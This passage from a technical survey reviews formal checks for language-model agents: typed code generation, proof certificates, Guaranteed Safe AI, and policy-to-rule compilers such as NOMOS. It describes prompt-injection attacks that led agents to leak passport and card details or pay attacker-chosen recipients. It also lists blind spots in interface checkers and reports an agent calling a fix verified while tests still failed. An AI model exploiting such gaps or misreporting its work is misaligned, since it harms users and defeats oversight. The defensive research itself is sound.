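One answer is to let the agent write its program in pieces and check each piece before it runs. ELBA, Zhou and colleagues' Haskell system, lets a program call the model again with what it has read so far. The model then writes the next piece, which must have the type required at that point. A program of type BibIO can only continue with more BibIO code, so reading a malicious web page can't give it permission to write arbitrary files. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property Haskell's types guarantee for all programs also holds for programs that call a model in this way.

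For information flow, ELBA uses an existing Haskell library that checks labels as the program runs. After the program reads untrusted data, the library blocks actions that require trusted data. A program can therefore compile and still stop with an error after some of its actions have taken effect.

With these checks on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, compared with 4 to 6 for CaMeL. It took about three times as long as CaMeL because it called the models more often. ELBA resisted all the standard attacks even without the checks, so the researchers simulated a worse case in which any model that read a planted instruction carried it out. Without the checks, between 16% and 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the checks, the benchmark counted 29 of the 2,940 attacks as successes because the agent opened a particular web address. The researchers reviewed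 those runs and concluded that none involved a security violation, which left no successful attacks.

Checking code as the agent writes it makes more tasks possible than a fixed plan does, but strict labels still block many legitimate actions. In this test, the checks lowered the share of tasks completed from 67–76% to 40–48%.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach in Scala. When a program reaches a point where it needs the model's help, the model writes code for that point, and the compiler checks the code together with the surrounding program. If the compiler finds an error, none of the new code runs. In one example, the program needs a whole number, but the model's code subtracts 50 from an account balance and then returns a sentence. An unchecked script could change the balance before the error appeared. LACUNA rejects the code before the balance changes and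 sends the error message back to the model.

LACUNA's results on τ²-bench were worse than those of the earlier Scala experiment. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks, while an agent with ordinary tool calls solved 90.0%. This gap of 14 percentage points is large, although Zhao and colleagues describe the results as on par. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the model's code on the retail tasks. With a weaker model, it rejected 89% of the code on the telecom tasks, and most turns made no progress.

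Zhao and colleagues also compare LACUNA with CaMeL and with TACIT, the system from *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, on all four AgentDojo settings. The table combines the settings, giving 949 attacked runs per model. Both models date from 2025, and the figures for CaMeL come from its designers.

| Design | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tasks completed, o4-mini | Successful attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Successful attacks, o4-mini |
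|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 45% | 76% | 0 | 1 |
| TACIT | 52% | 56% | 0 | 1 |
| LACUNA | 57% | 59% | 7 | 1 |

No design did best with both models. CaMeL's result with Gemini is low partly because it completed only 2 of 140 travel runs. On the Slack tasks, CaMeL's designers reported 49% and 69%, much higher than the 21% to 29% that Zhou and colleagues measured under attack with CaMeL's policies on. Figures for CaMeL are therefore hard to compare without knowing which policies it enforced.

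The successful attacks also show a limit of capabilities. If a task requires an agent to send messages, the compiler will accept code that sends the wrong message, so the protection depends on how narrowly the developer limits the permissions for each task.

A compiler that checks a program in pieces also can't check how later pieces will use the results of earlier ones. If a piece of code writes a file and then calls the model to choose the next step, the compiler can't determine whether the model will read the file. An airline could use both approaches by verifying its cancellation procedure as a complete plan and letting the agent read a customer's letter and decide whether to start it.

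## Proofs and certificates attached to an output or action

The checkers in the previous section had to determine without help whether a plan or program was acceptable. The producer of a program can instead supply a proof that it is acceptable, so the checker only has to confirm that each step of the proof is valid.

Attaching a proof helps because finding a proof is often much harder than checking one. For example, it takes some work to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. It doesn't matter who found the numbers or how. Similarly, a checker can safely take a proof from an unreliable language model, or even from an attacker, because a wrong proof will fail the check.

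### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied this idea to programs from untrusted sources that run inside an operating system's kernel, its most privileged part. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), sets out the method in more detail:

1. The consumer, who will run the program, publishes a safety policy. It lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each, and states what must hold when the program starts and ends.
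2. The producer writes the program and gives each loop an invariant, a statement that holds at the start of every pass through the loop.
3. A simple program turns the code and the policy into a formula called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
4. The producer finds a proof of the formula by any method and sends it with the code.
5. The consumer computes the formula again from the code it received, and a small checker tests whether the proof establishes that formula.
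6. If it does, the consumer can run the code any number of times without further checks.

Suppose a program adds up an array, which is a numbered list in memory with elements a[0] to a[n−1]:

```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n:                  invariant: 0 ≤ i
    total = total + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The policy allows the program to read a[i] only if 0 ≤ i < n, because any other index would refer to memory outside the array. The verification condition has three parts:

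```
Start:   0 ≤ 0
Read:    if 0 ≤ i and i < n, then 0 ≤ i and i < n
Repeat:  if 0 ≤ i and i < n, then 0 ≤ i + 1
```

The third part comes from the last line of the loop. The invariant has to hold again after that line, when i has increased by 1, so the formula contains i + 1 in place of i. The first two parts are obviously true, and the third has a short proof:

```
1.  0 ≤ i          assumption
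2.  i ≤ i + 1      rule of arithmetic
3.  0 ≤ i + 1      from 1 and 2: if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z
```

The checker compares each line with a fixed list of rules and never has to search. Necula says a basic version of his checker takes only a couple of pages of code.

Changing the program shows what the proof does and doesn't cover:

| Change to the program | Does a valid proof exist? | What the program would do |
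|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Add up the array |
| `i < n` becomes `i <= n` | No | Read past the end of the array |
| `total + a[i]` becomes `total - a[i]` | Yes, the same one | Stay inside the array but give the wrong total |
| Delete `i = i + 1` | Yes, a slightly different one | Stay inside the array but never finish |

In the second row, the "Read" part would require proving that i < n whenever i ≤ n, which is false when i = n. Attaching the old proof doesn't help, because the consumer computes the formula from the changed code. In the last two rows, the program is useless but obeys the policy. Necula's example, a function that adds the numbers in a list, has the same limitation: his policy requires it to read only valid memory and, if it finishes, to return an integer, so a function that always returned 0 would pass.

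The guarantee also depends on the checker, the rules of proof, the processor and the program that computes the formula. Necula admits he chose his arithmetic rules somewhat haphazardly, and a false rule could let the checker accept unsafe code.

One advantage of the method is speed. Necula describes programs that select which network messages an application receives. With proofs attached, they ran ten times faster than equivalent programs in an interpreted language that checked memory accesses at run time. The main obstacle was finding the proofs. A simple automatic prover was enough for these small programs, but Necula doubted that it would work for programs of realistic size. He suggested that compilers could generate proofs as they translate code, and that code producers could add run-time checks to make the proofs easier. For example, if a program checks that an index received from elsewhere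 is in range just before using it, the proof becomes trivial.

### Proofs as a condition for action

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose in *Provably Safe Systems* to extend this method to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least broadly human-level abilities. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false mathematical statement, so people could require a proof of safety for every action an AGI recommends and check it without trusting the AGI's goals.

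Their proposal places the checkers in secure hardware, so every dangerous machine would in effect contain a reference monitor. A drone would not fly, a DNA synthesiser would not run and a computer chip would not execute a program without a valid proof that the action met a formal specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to discover algorithms and other AI tools to turn these into ordinary code with proofs. The most powerful programs in use would generally not be networks, which they consider too messy to verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted a Python program from it, and the researchers used Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly. The proof doesn't cover the network itself, and Tegmark calls this a toy example.

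Most of the proposal is untested. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that a requirement like "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to specify formally, so they suggest starting with easier ones, such as preventing anyone from logging in to a computer without valid credentials.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, bring several such proposals together in a framework with three components:

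- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

A shield for a learned controller has the same components on a small scale: rules, a model of the environment and a program that finds the safe actions. The framework also covers far more open-ended settings, including household robots, medical advice and plans to stabilise the climate. It needs a world model because most harms depend on what happens after an output. For example, a rule that a car must not hit pedestrians can't be used to check steering commands without a model that predicts how cars and people will move after each command.

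The guarantee does not have to be a proof that harm is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues admit three main kinds:

| Kind of guarantee | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The system meets the specification in every case the model allows | Whether the model and specification are right |
| Proven bound on probability | The chance of a violation, according to the model, is no higher than a stated figure | The same, and violations within the bound |
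| Estimate that converges | The estimated risk approaches a correct bound as the computer does more work | The same, and how far off the estimate is when the computer stops |

They also rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary testing is near the bottom. They consider only the top three levels strong, and the lowest of these requires knowing how much of the system's possible behaviour the verifier has not yet covered.

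Uncertainty about the world model weakens the guarantee from a formal proof. Suppose a proof shows that a system will obey a rule for n steps, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the system will obey the rule in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world, which a proof cannot supply. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, among other things, approving a system only for a limited time and then verifying it again.

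### Whether the world can be modelled

Critics mainly doubt that anyone can model bodies, people or societies well enough for a proof to mean much. Dalrymple and colleagues give one example of a system that screens DNA sequences and proves that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Such a proof would require a model of how molecular structures cause disease. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares this requirement to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

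Existing proofs about machines usually cover much less. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the design of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The verification could rule out design errors but didn't cover the landing itself. Even within computing, Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

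Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and give three replies:

- The model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount.
- The most worrying scenarios involve AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably. If AI can predict the world that well, sufficiently accurate models must be possible.
- Every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

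The second reply is the weakest. An AI needs only one working plan to cause harm, so a guarantee has to cover every plan the checker would accept. An AI may also predict the world in a way that people can't inspect. The third reply is right that other methods also rely on assumptions. Stating these assumptions lets outsiders challenge them but does not make them true.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, develops the first reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a model can be accurate without being exact, as long as it over-approximates. For example, if a model specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and this is true, a proof can use that bound even if the exact temperature is unknown.

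This is correct, but it does not show that such a model would be useful. A model that allowed any DNA sequence to have any effect on the body would be an over-approximation, and a checker using it would reject every sequence. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that people can build over-approximations that avoid this problem. Another commenter asks what an over-approximation of human psychology would look like. Ammann's reply has no worked example for biology or psychology.

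Omohundro answers the DNA objection differently in the same discussion. He writes that he and Tegmark proposed that a biosafety board approve a list of sequences and the synthesiser make only those; they never proposed judging automatically which sequences are safe. This is much more feasible than automatic judgement, because checking whether a sequence is on a list requires no biology. But it is narrower than the screening system in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, which he also co-wrote. The board would have to make the difficult judgements, and researchers would need its approval before making anything new.

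Some of the disagreement is about how much the framework promises. One critic thought its advocates were claiming to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can allow some probability of harm. Ammann argues that the approach deserves serious investment, but she doesn't claim that it will certainly succeed or remove all risks from AI.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that advocates use well-understood, closed settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but use AI that acts in the open world to argue that it is important. These replies do not fully answer that objection. He also called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and several projects already had funding. Dalrymple and colleagues' position paper does not test a complete system of this kind.

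### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics avoids the problem of modelling the world, because the statement to prove is already about abstract objects. A theorem in Lean, the proof language mentioned earlier, has a formal statement followed by a proof. This is the third part of the array example:

```
theorem next_index (i : Int) (h : 0 ≤ i) : 0 ≤ i + 1 := by omega
```

Everything before ":=" is the statement, and omega is a procedure that searches for proofs about whole numbers. Lean's small core, the kernel, checks the proof that omega finds. A mistake by omega, or by a language model writing the proof instead, could leave a true theorem unproved but could not make a correct kernel accept a false one.

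If a new result has a Lean proof, Lean's kernel can check the argument, so readers have to examine only the formal statement and its definitions instead of the whole argument.

Checking that a formal statement matches the intended claim still matters, because a valid proof establishes only the formal statement. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A formula that uses it can therefore mean something different in Lean than in a textbook.

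AI systems could find many formal proofs by 2022. Tegmark and Omohundro report that a 2020 model from OpenAI proved 56.5% of theorems from Metamath, a formal proof system, and that a 2022 system from Meta proved 82.6%. People had already proved these theorems, so the figures are weak evidence for their further claim that machine learning can discover proofs too complex for people to create. The figures also do not show whether anyone can write accurate statements about drones or diseases.

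### Lean proofs about agent workflows

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check workflows, which tell a language-model agent what steps to take in a task. A language model writes preconditions and postconditions for each step, and Lean checks that earlier steps establish everything a later step needs. One workflow told the agent to confirm a software fix using evidence from an earlier step, but was set up to run each step without access to the earlier conversation. The check found this mistake before the workflow ran.

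The proof explicitly assumes that whenever a step's preconditions hold, the language model can carry out the step so that its postconditions hold too. A valid proof therefore shows that the instructions fit together, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow them successfully. In one run of a workflow that had passed, GPT-5.2 treated a fix as verified although some tests were still failing. A separate stage examines recorded runs for such failures, but it relies partly on a language model's judgement.

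To test the method, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 generate 40 workflows. For each set of tasks, they randomly chose three that passed the Lean check and three that failed, and ran them with five models:

| Tasks | Success, workflows that passed | Success, workflows that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hard programming problems | 58.3% | 43.5% |
| 100 questions about AI research papers | 36.6% | 27.5% |

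The workflows that passed did better with every model on both sets of tasks. Each group had only three workflows, so some of the difference may come from which ones the researchers chose. Those that passed also tended to have better instructions for retrying after a failure. The experiment shows that passing the check is a sign of a better workflow, but it does not isolate the effect of correcting the errors that Lean finds.

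Wang and colleagues also used the results of their checks to revise workflows after failed runs. They tested this on 20 questions about research papers, all of which the agents had initially answered incorrectly. The share of questions solved was about 7 percentage points higher than with revision by a language model alone. None of these tests measured whether the proofs prevent harmful actions.

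### Cryptographic certificates for actions

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent attach a proof to each action when the receiver cannot inspect the agent or some of the data behind its request. This certificate would show that the request meets a formal policy, whereas a digital signature can show who sent it.

The first step is to turn the policy into an equation whose result is 0 if the action complies and more than 0 if it doesn't. Gabbay's translation works as follows:

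- "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², which is 0 only if they are equal.
- "A and B" becomes A + B, which is 0 only if both are 0.
- "A or B" becomes A × B, which is 0 if either is 0.
- A condition such as "x is less than 24" becomes 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false.

Suppose an airline allows a cancellation if no flight has been flown and the booking is less than 24 hours old, or if the airline itself cancelled the flight. Let F be the number of flights flown, let L be 0 if the booking is less than 24 hours old and 1 otherwise, and let C be 1 if the airline cancelled and 0 otherwise. The policy becomes

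(F² + L) × (C − 1)² = 0.

| Case | F | L | C | Result | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booked 3 hours ago | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0 + 0) × 1 = 0 | Yes |
| Booked 26 hours ago | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0 + 1) × 1 = 1 | No |
| Booked 26 hours ago, airline cancelled | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0 + 1) × 0 = 0 | Yes |

The agent, or a program working with it, then uses a cryptographic method to produce a short proof that the equation holds. The receiver can check this proof without repeating the calculation and, with some methods, without seeing private data. The certificate also identifies the policy, the action, the public data and the settings of the proof system. In Gabbay's notation, a valid certificate establishes the statement

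∃w. R(pub, w) = 0,

which means that some private data w exists that satisfies the equation R together with the public data pub. Unlike a Lean proof, it does so only under the assumptions of the cryptographic method and with a small chance of error.

The claim is only that some w exists that satisfies the equation, so if the booking's creation time is part of w and nothing connects it to the airline's records, the agent can pick any time that works. To prevent this, the equation has to include evidence that the agent cannot invent, such as the airline's booking system's signature on the record.

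An action without a certificate may still be correct. In one of Gabbay's examples, the check rejects the true claim that 2² = 4 because the supporting step, 2¹ = 2, is missing. Gabbay also stresses that a certificate cannot show that the policy was well chosen or that the program translating it into equations has no bugs.

The paper gives the mathematics and a design but no working system or benchmarks, and it leaves open how much work it takes to produce certificates. The airline would gain little from certificates for its own agent, because a gate can read the records and evaluate the rule directly. Certificates make more sense between organisations, for example if a travel company's agent has to show an airline that a request complies with an agreed policy without revealing the customer's file.

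## Turning a written policy into rules a machine can check

A certificate can prove that a request meets a formal policy, but companies write most of their policies in ordinary language. A person or a language model has to translate such a policy into formal rules before a checker can enforce it. Even a checker that works perfectly will enforce any mistakes in the translation.

Suppose the airline's policy lets customers cancel a booking within 24 hours of making it, and requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation first. Four kinds of error are possible:

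- Omission: nobody writes a rule about confirmation.
- Mistranslation: the rule counts the 24 hours from the latest change to the booking instead of from its creation.
- Inoperable rule: the rule can never fire, or it blocks every call. For example, it might read the booking's age from an argument that the cancellation tool doesn't have.
- Inadequate policy: the rules match the policy exactly, but the policy doesn't require the agent to find out who is asking.

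### How NOMOS compiles a policy

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns a policy document into a gate. It works in four passes, and only the second uses a language model:

1. Parse: ordinary code splits the document into clauses.
2. Extract: a language model reads each clause and proposes candidate rules by completing the phrase "block when", using a fixed list of conditions. It does this five times.
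3. Resolve: ordinary code checks each candidate and repairs or rejects those that could not work. It then merges duplicates and keeps the rules that most of the five runs agree on.
4. Materialise: the compiler writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

For the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", the result is:

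```
Type:       forbidden
Tool:       update_reservation_flights
Condition:  cabin_is_basic_economy
```

A "forbidden" rule makes the gate block a tool while a condition is true, and a precondition makes it block the tool until a condition becomes true. If a fact is missing, a "forbidden" rule lets the call through, but a precondition blocks it. The compiler therefore prioritises preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

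The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent's claim that the user has approved a payment has no effect. Each confirmation covers only one attempt, so the agent has to ask again before retrying a failed booking.

For each domain, people still have to write the list of conditions, the code that evaluates each one, and two tables. The first table shows which tools can change a condition's result, and the second shows which arguments the condition reads. The three customer-service domains in the study needed 34 conditions in total.

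### The authentication deadlock

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. The language model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the agent has authenticated the customer.

This rule also blocks the two tools that look up a user ID, find_user_id_by_name_zip and find_user_id_by_email. The agent has no other way to authenticate a customer, so no conversation could get past this point.

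The third pass catches the problem without using any information about authentication. From the set T of tools that a rule blocks, the compiler removes any that are in E, the set of tools that can lift the block, which leaves T \ E. The repaired rule still protects ten tools, including those for cancelling and returning orders, but no longer blocks the two lookups.

This and other structural defects were common in the model's raw output:

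| Defect | Airline candidates | Retail candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Rule blocks a tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Confirmation required for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| Condition reads an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain can ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| Rule covers all tools and the compiler can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

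The five extraction runs often produced the same candidate, so these percentages are not shares of the policy's clauses. After merging and voting, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

Yu and colleagues ran a separate extraction with all the checks switched off. It produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not function, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could not function. A larger commercial model also made such mistakes. One of its airline rules required authentication, but the airline domain has no tool for that, so the rule would have blocked all 14 tools.

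The deadlock check examines one rule at a time, so two rules can each pass and still deadlock if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other. The researchers built such a pair, and the gate loaded it without flagging a problem.

### Replaying recorded runs

A rule can be structurally sound and still have the wrong meaning. In a telecom domain that the researchers used during development, the policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that blocks payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

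The payment rule passed all the structural checks despite its error. To catch such errors, Yu and colleagues replay the rules over recorded runs of an agent without a gate. For each pair of rule and tool, they count the calls the rule would have refused in runs where the agent completed its task. The payment rule would have refused 47 of 49 calls in those runs (95.9%). The same condition also applied to the tool for restoring a suspended phone line, where it made sense and would have refused none of 44 calls, so only the payment pairing needed repair.

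The test flags a pair when it refuses at least 90% of these calls. No pair in the airline or retail rules reached that level, although one would have refused 5 of 6 calls. A replay gives only indirect evidence, because an agent can break a rule and still complete its task, and a live agent might find another way after a refusal. The replay also doesn't show whether a rule never fires because it is broken or because nobody violated it.

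### Violations before and after

The main tests used τ²-bench. Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open-weight model, was the agent and also did the extraction. To avoid scoring the gate with its own rules, the researchers wrote a second set by hand (16 rules for the airline and 11 for retail) and applied it to the recorded runs.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
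| State-changing calls that broke a rule | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Neither change in task completion is statistically significant, but on the airline tasks the agent became significantly more likely to succeed in two, three or four runs of the same task. When the agent was Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, violations on the airline tasks fell from 86.9% to 7.1% of state-changing calls, and task completion rose from 22.8% to 46.8%.

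The size of the fall depends on how one reads the policy. The scoring rules require a separate confirmation for every change. If a customer's single "yes" can cover several changes the agent announced together, the rates are only 36.8% and 13.6% without the gate, and 2.6% and 5.3% with it. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes with the gate as without it, because the gate blocked 226 attempts.

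All three researchers work for a company called Corners, and the paper is a preprint. They published the compiled rules and the scoring rules, but not the compiler or the gate, so outsiders can't repeat the whole experiment.

### Errors that the checks missed

The basic-economy rule above mistranslates the policy. It blocks every use of the tool for changing flights, but customers also need this tool to change cabin, which another clause allows basic-economy passengers to do. None of the structural checks could detect this. The handwritten scoring rules contained the same mistake, so they counted ten permitted cabin changes as violations and would not have revealed the gate's error. The researchers found it by having a language model review refused calls against the full policy, then comparing its objections with the transcripts.

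A clause can also be missing from both the compiled rules that the gate enforces and the scoring rules used to measure violations, so that it is neither enforced nor measured. An audit of 160 calls showed that the scoring rules had missed violations of two retail clauses, one about where a refund may go and one against exchanging an item for itself. The compiled rules had left out both clauses too. Adding them to the scoring rules raised the measured violation rate with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%, so the original scoring rules had missed about half of the remaining violations. The compiler proposed rules for only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy, though some sections may contain nothing that a gate could enforce.

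A mistranslated rule can also be too weak. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, the policy allowed the agent to create a calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants. The compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some change. One user had asked the agent to send an email, so the gate allowed a calendar event that an attacker had requested.

### The comparison with Progent

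Yu and colleagues also compared their gate with Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In the version they tested, a language model writes Progent's rules from each user's request. NOMOS compiles one fixed set of rules from a policy document. AgentDojo has no such document, so the researchers wrote a one-page policy themselves and revised it after watching it block legitimate work. Both systems used Gemma 4 26B:

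| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, under attack | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Without an attack, Progent reduced the share of legitimate work completed by 16.7 percentage points, and NOMOS reduced it by 8.3. With only 16 user tasks, the difference between the two is not statistically significant.

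Most of the attacks that got past Progent exploited requests such as one to pay a bill "like last month". Such a request doesn't include an account, so rules based on it can't restrict who receives the money. NOMOS's rule allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the transaction history. The rule stopped the attacks but also blocked a legitimate payment to an account that appeared only in the bill.

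The comparison favours NOMOS in some respects. Its developers ran both systems and wrote the policy for one of them. Progent's developers report no successful attacks with handwritten rules, but their public code doesn't include those rules.

Banking is also a fairly easy case, because users usually name the people they want to pay. On the Slack tasks, the agent often has to post to a channel or open a link that it finds while reading. The compiled rules stopped every attack there, but when there was no attack, they cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 90.5% to 14.3%.

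### Contracts, tests and solvers

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a policy function in Python, along with a contract of preconditions and postconditions. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or chooses the most plausible reading if no user is available. It generates tests, and then a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function meets its contract. If a test or proof fails, the model revises the code.

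The proof compares two things that a language model wrote from the same text. Suppose it misreads a limit of 24 hours as 48 and produces this:

```
def may_cancel(hours, flown):
    return hours < 48 and not flown

Contract: the result is true exactly when hours < 48 and flown is false
```

The proof succeeds even though both parts are wrong. Miculicich and colleagues accept that the guarantee is sound only if the user confirms that the contract matches their intent. Another language model also has to find the function's arguments in the agent's data at run time, and the proof doesn't cover that model's mistakes.

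In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, the full system reduced the attack success rate from 51.9% to 0%. But the rate had already reached 0% before the researchers added the proof step, so this experiment doesn't show that the proofs stopped any attacks. The agent completed 38.1% of tasks when the system just blocked an action that violated a policy, and 63.3% when the system stopped only the offending tool call and told the agent which policy it had broken.

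*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM, 2025) uses tests instead of proofs. A language model first links passages of the policy to tools and invents examples of permitted and forbidden requests. Other software turns the examples into tests, and a model rewrites the guard code until it passes them or runs out of attempts.

The first step can miss parts of the policy. On an airline policy, GPT-4o found only 77% of the passages that people had linked to the tools, and a missed passage produces neither code nor a test. The researchers consider this worse than including irrelevant passages, because a reviewer can delete those more easily than find a missing one. They also wrote 61 tests by hand to check the guard code independently. The best code passed 82% of these on average when people had done the linking and 75% when GPT-4o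 had done it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translate policies into Cedar, the access-rule language mentioned earlier. Cedar's tools reject rules that have bad syntax, use undefined names, contradict each other, or have no effect. A language model then compares the rules with the original text. Cedar keeps no memory between requests, so it needs a separate record to enforce rules about the order of actions.

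Mondl and colleagues tested the translation on an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of those rules by hand. When the team replayed recorded runs, the translated rules blocked more runs than the hand-coded ones had, which the team takes as evidence of better coverage. But the translated rules blocked all 89 unattacked runs in which an agent with the benchmark's standard tools tried to write to a record. A single rule forbidding all writing would have had the same result, and the study didn't measure how much work the agent could still do.

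Yu and colleagues describe work by Winston and colleagues, who translate policies into constraints with a language model's help and a person's guidance. A solver then evaluates the constraints on every tool call. Such constraints can express more complicated conditions than a fixed list can, but the solver becomes part of the trusted computing base, and the person guiding the translation still has to notice if a constraint doesn't match the policy.

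Some clauses are hard to check with any of these methods because they depend on meaning. In *PROBE* (2026), which tests a flight-booking agent, ordinary code could check 16 of 20 policies. For the other four, including one that requires explicit confirmation, a language model acted as the judge during training. Code written to recognise meaning can be fragile. *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that FORGE's published airline rules look for certain keywords in the conversation, so a customer who phrases a request differently may not trigger them. *VIGIL* (2026) instead tells its translating model to write "Unsupported" when it can't connect a rule to anything the checker can observe, so reviewers at least have a list of those gaps.

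### What each method can detect

The most direct way to find omissions is to read the policy clause by clause. He and colleagues did this for SOTERIA after a language model had drafted the rules. They confirmed that every clause about changing data that could be enforced using only a record of tool calls had at least one formal rule. This would take more work for a real company, whose policies may be much longer and change often.

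| Method | Omission | Mistranslation | Inoperable rule | Inadequate policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural checks on each rule | No | No | Most, but not all conflicts between rules | No |
| Replaying recorded runs | No | If the rule blocks many successful calls | If the rule blocks too much | No |
| Proving that code meets a contract | No | If the code and contract disagree | If the contract rules it out | No |
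| Tests generated from the policy | No | If the code and tests disagree | Usually | No |
| Cedar's analysis tools | No | No | Contradictions and rules without effect | No |
| Independent rules or tests written by people | If they include the clause | Unless they repeat the mistake | Usually | No |
| Clause-by-clause review | Yes | Often | Sometimes | If the reviewer questions the policy |

Automatic methods are best at finding inoperable rules, because a program can recognise a deadlock or a contradiction without knowing what the policy's writers wanted. Finding an omission or mistranslation requires a second reading of the policy, preferably by someone who hasn't seen the first. A language model can provide one cheaply, but it may be unreliable. In the audit of the NOMOS scoring rules, a model disagreed with the rules on 77 of 159 calls, and the transcripts showed that it had the facts wrong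 in 30 of them.

### When the policy is inadequate

Even a perfect translation of the policy into rules would not have stopped one of the attacks on AgentDojo's travel tasks. The user asked the agent to email a certain address, and planted instructions led it to include the user's passport and credit-card numbers. The policy forbade sending such details only if the user hadn't named the address, so the gate followed the policy when it allowed the email.

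The banking policy has a similar weakness. It permits payments to anyone in the transaction history, so an attacker who got their own account into that history would become an approved recipient. AgentDojo's attacks can't create transactions, so their 0% success rate doesn't cover this kind of attack. Yu and colleagues suggest adding conditions to the policy, such as allowing payments only to people the user has paid before.

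It can be hard to tell whether the policy or the translation is at fault. In 8 of 288 attacked banking runs, the gate stopped payments to the attacker, but the agent sent the money requested by the planted instructions to someone in the transaction history instead. With Llama 3.3, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and involved $41,250. Yu and colleagues conclude that the policy permits these payments because the recipients were known. But another clause of the same policy forbids any change that the account holder hasn't asked for. The compiled version of that clause treats every payment to a known recipient as requested, so the error looks more like a mistranslation than a flaw in the policy.

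## What a checker at the interface cannot see

A policy can be well written and correctly translated and still fail to prevent harm, because the checker can only judge what appears at the interface. This can happen in three ways:

- Unmediated channel: an effect reaches the world without passing the checker. For example, the airline's agent might have an ordinary network connection in addition to its tools.
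- Opaque tool: the checker receives the call, but the arguments don't show what the call will do. "Run report.py" could read any file and contact any website.
- Permitted form: the checker knows exactly what the action is, and a legitimate action would look the same. A coding agent that may edit a file can put a harmful change in it.

The remedy depends on why the checker can't see a harmful action. If the system can act through a channel that bypasses the checker, engineers have to close that channel or route it through the checker. If a call runs a tool whose effects can't be read from the call itself, the checker can observe what the tool does instead. If the harmful action takes a permitted form, better observation doesn't help, because somebody has to judge the content.

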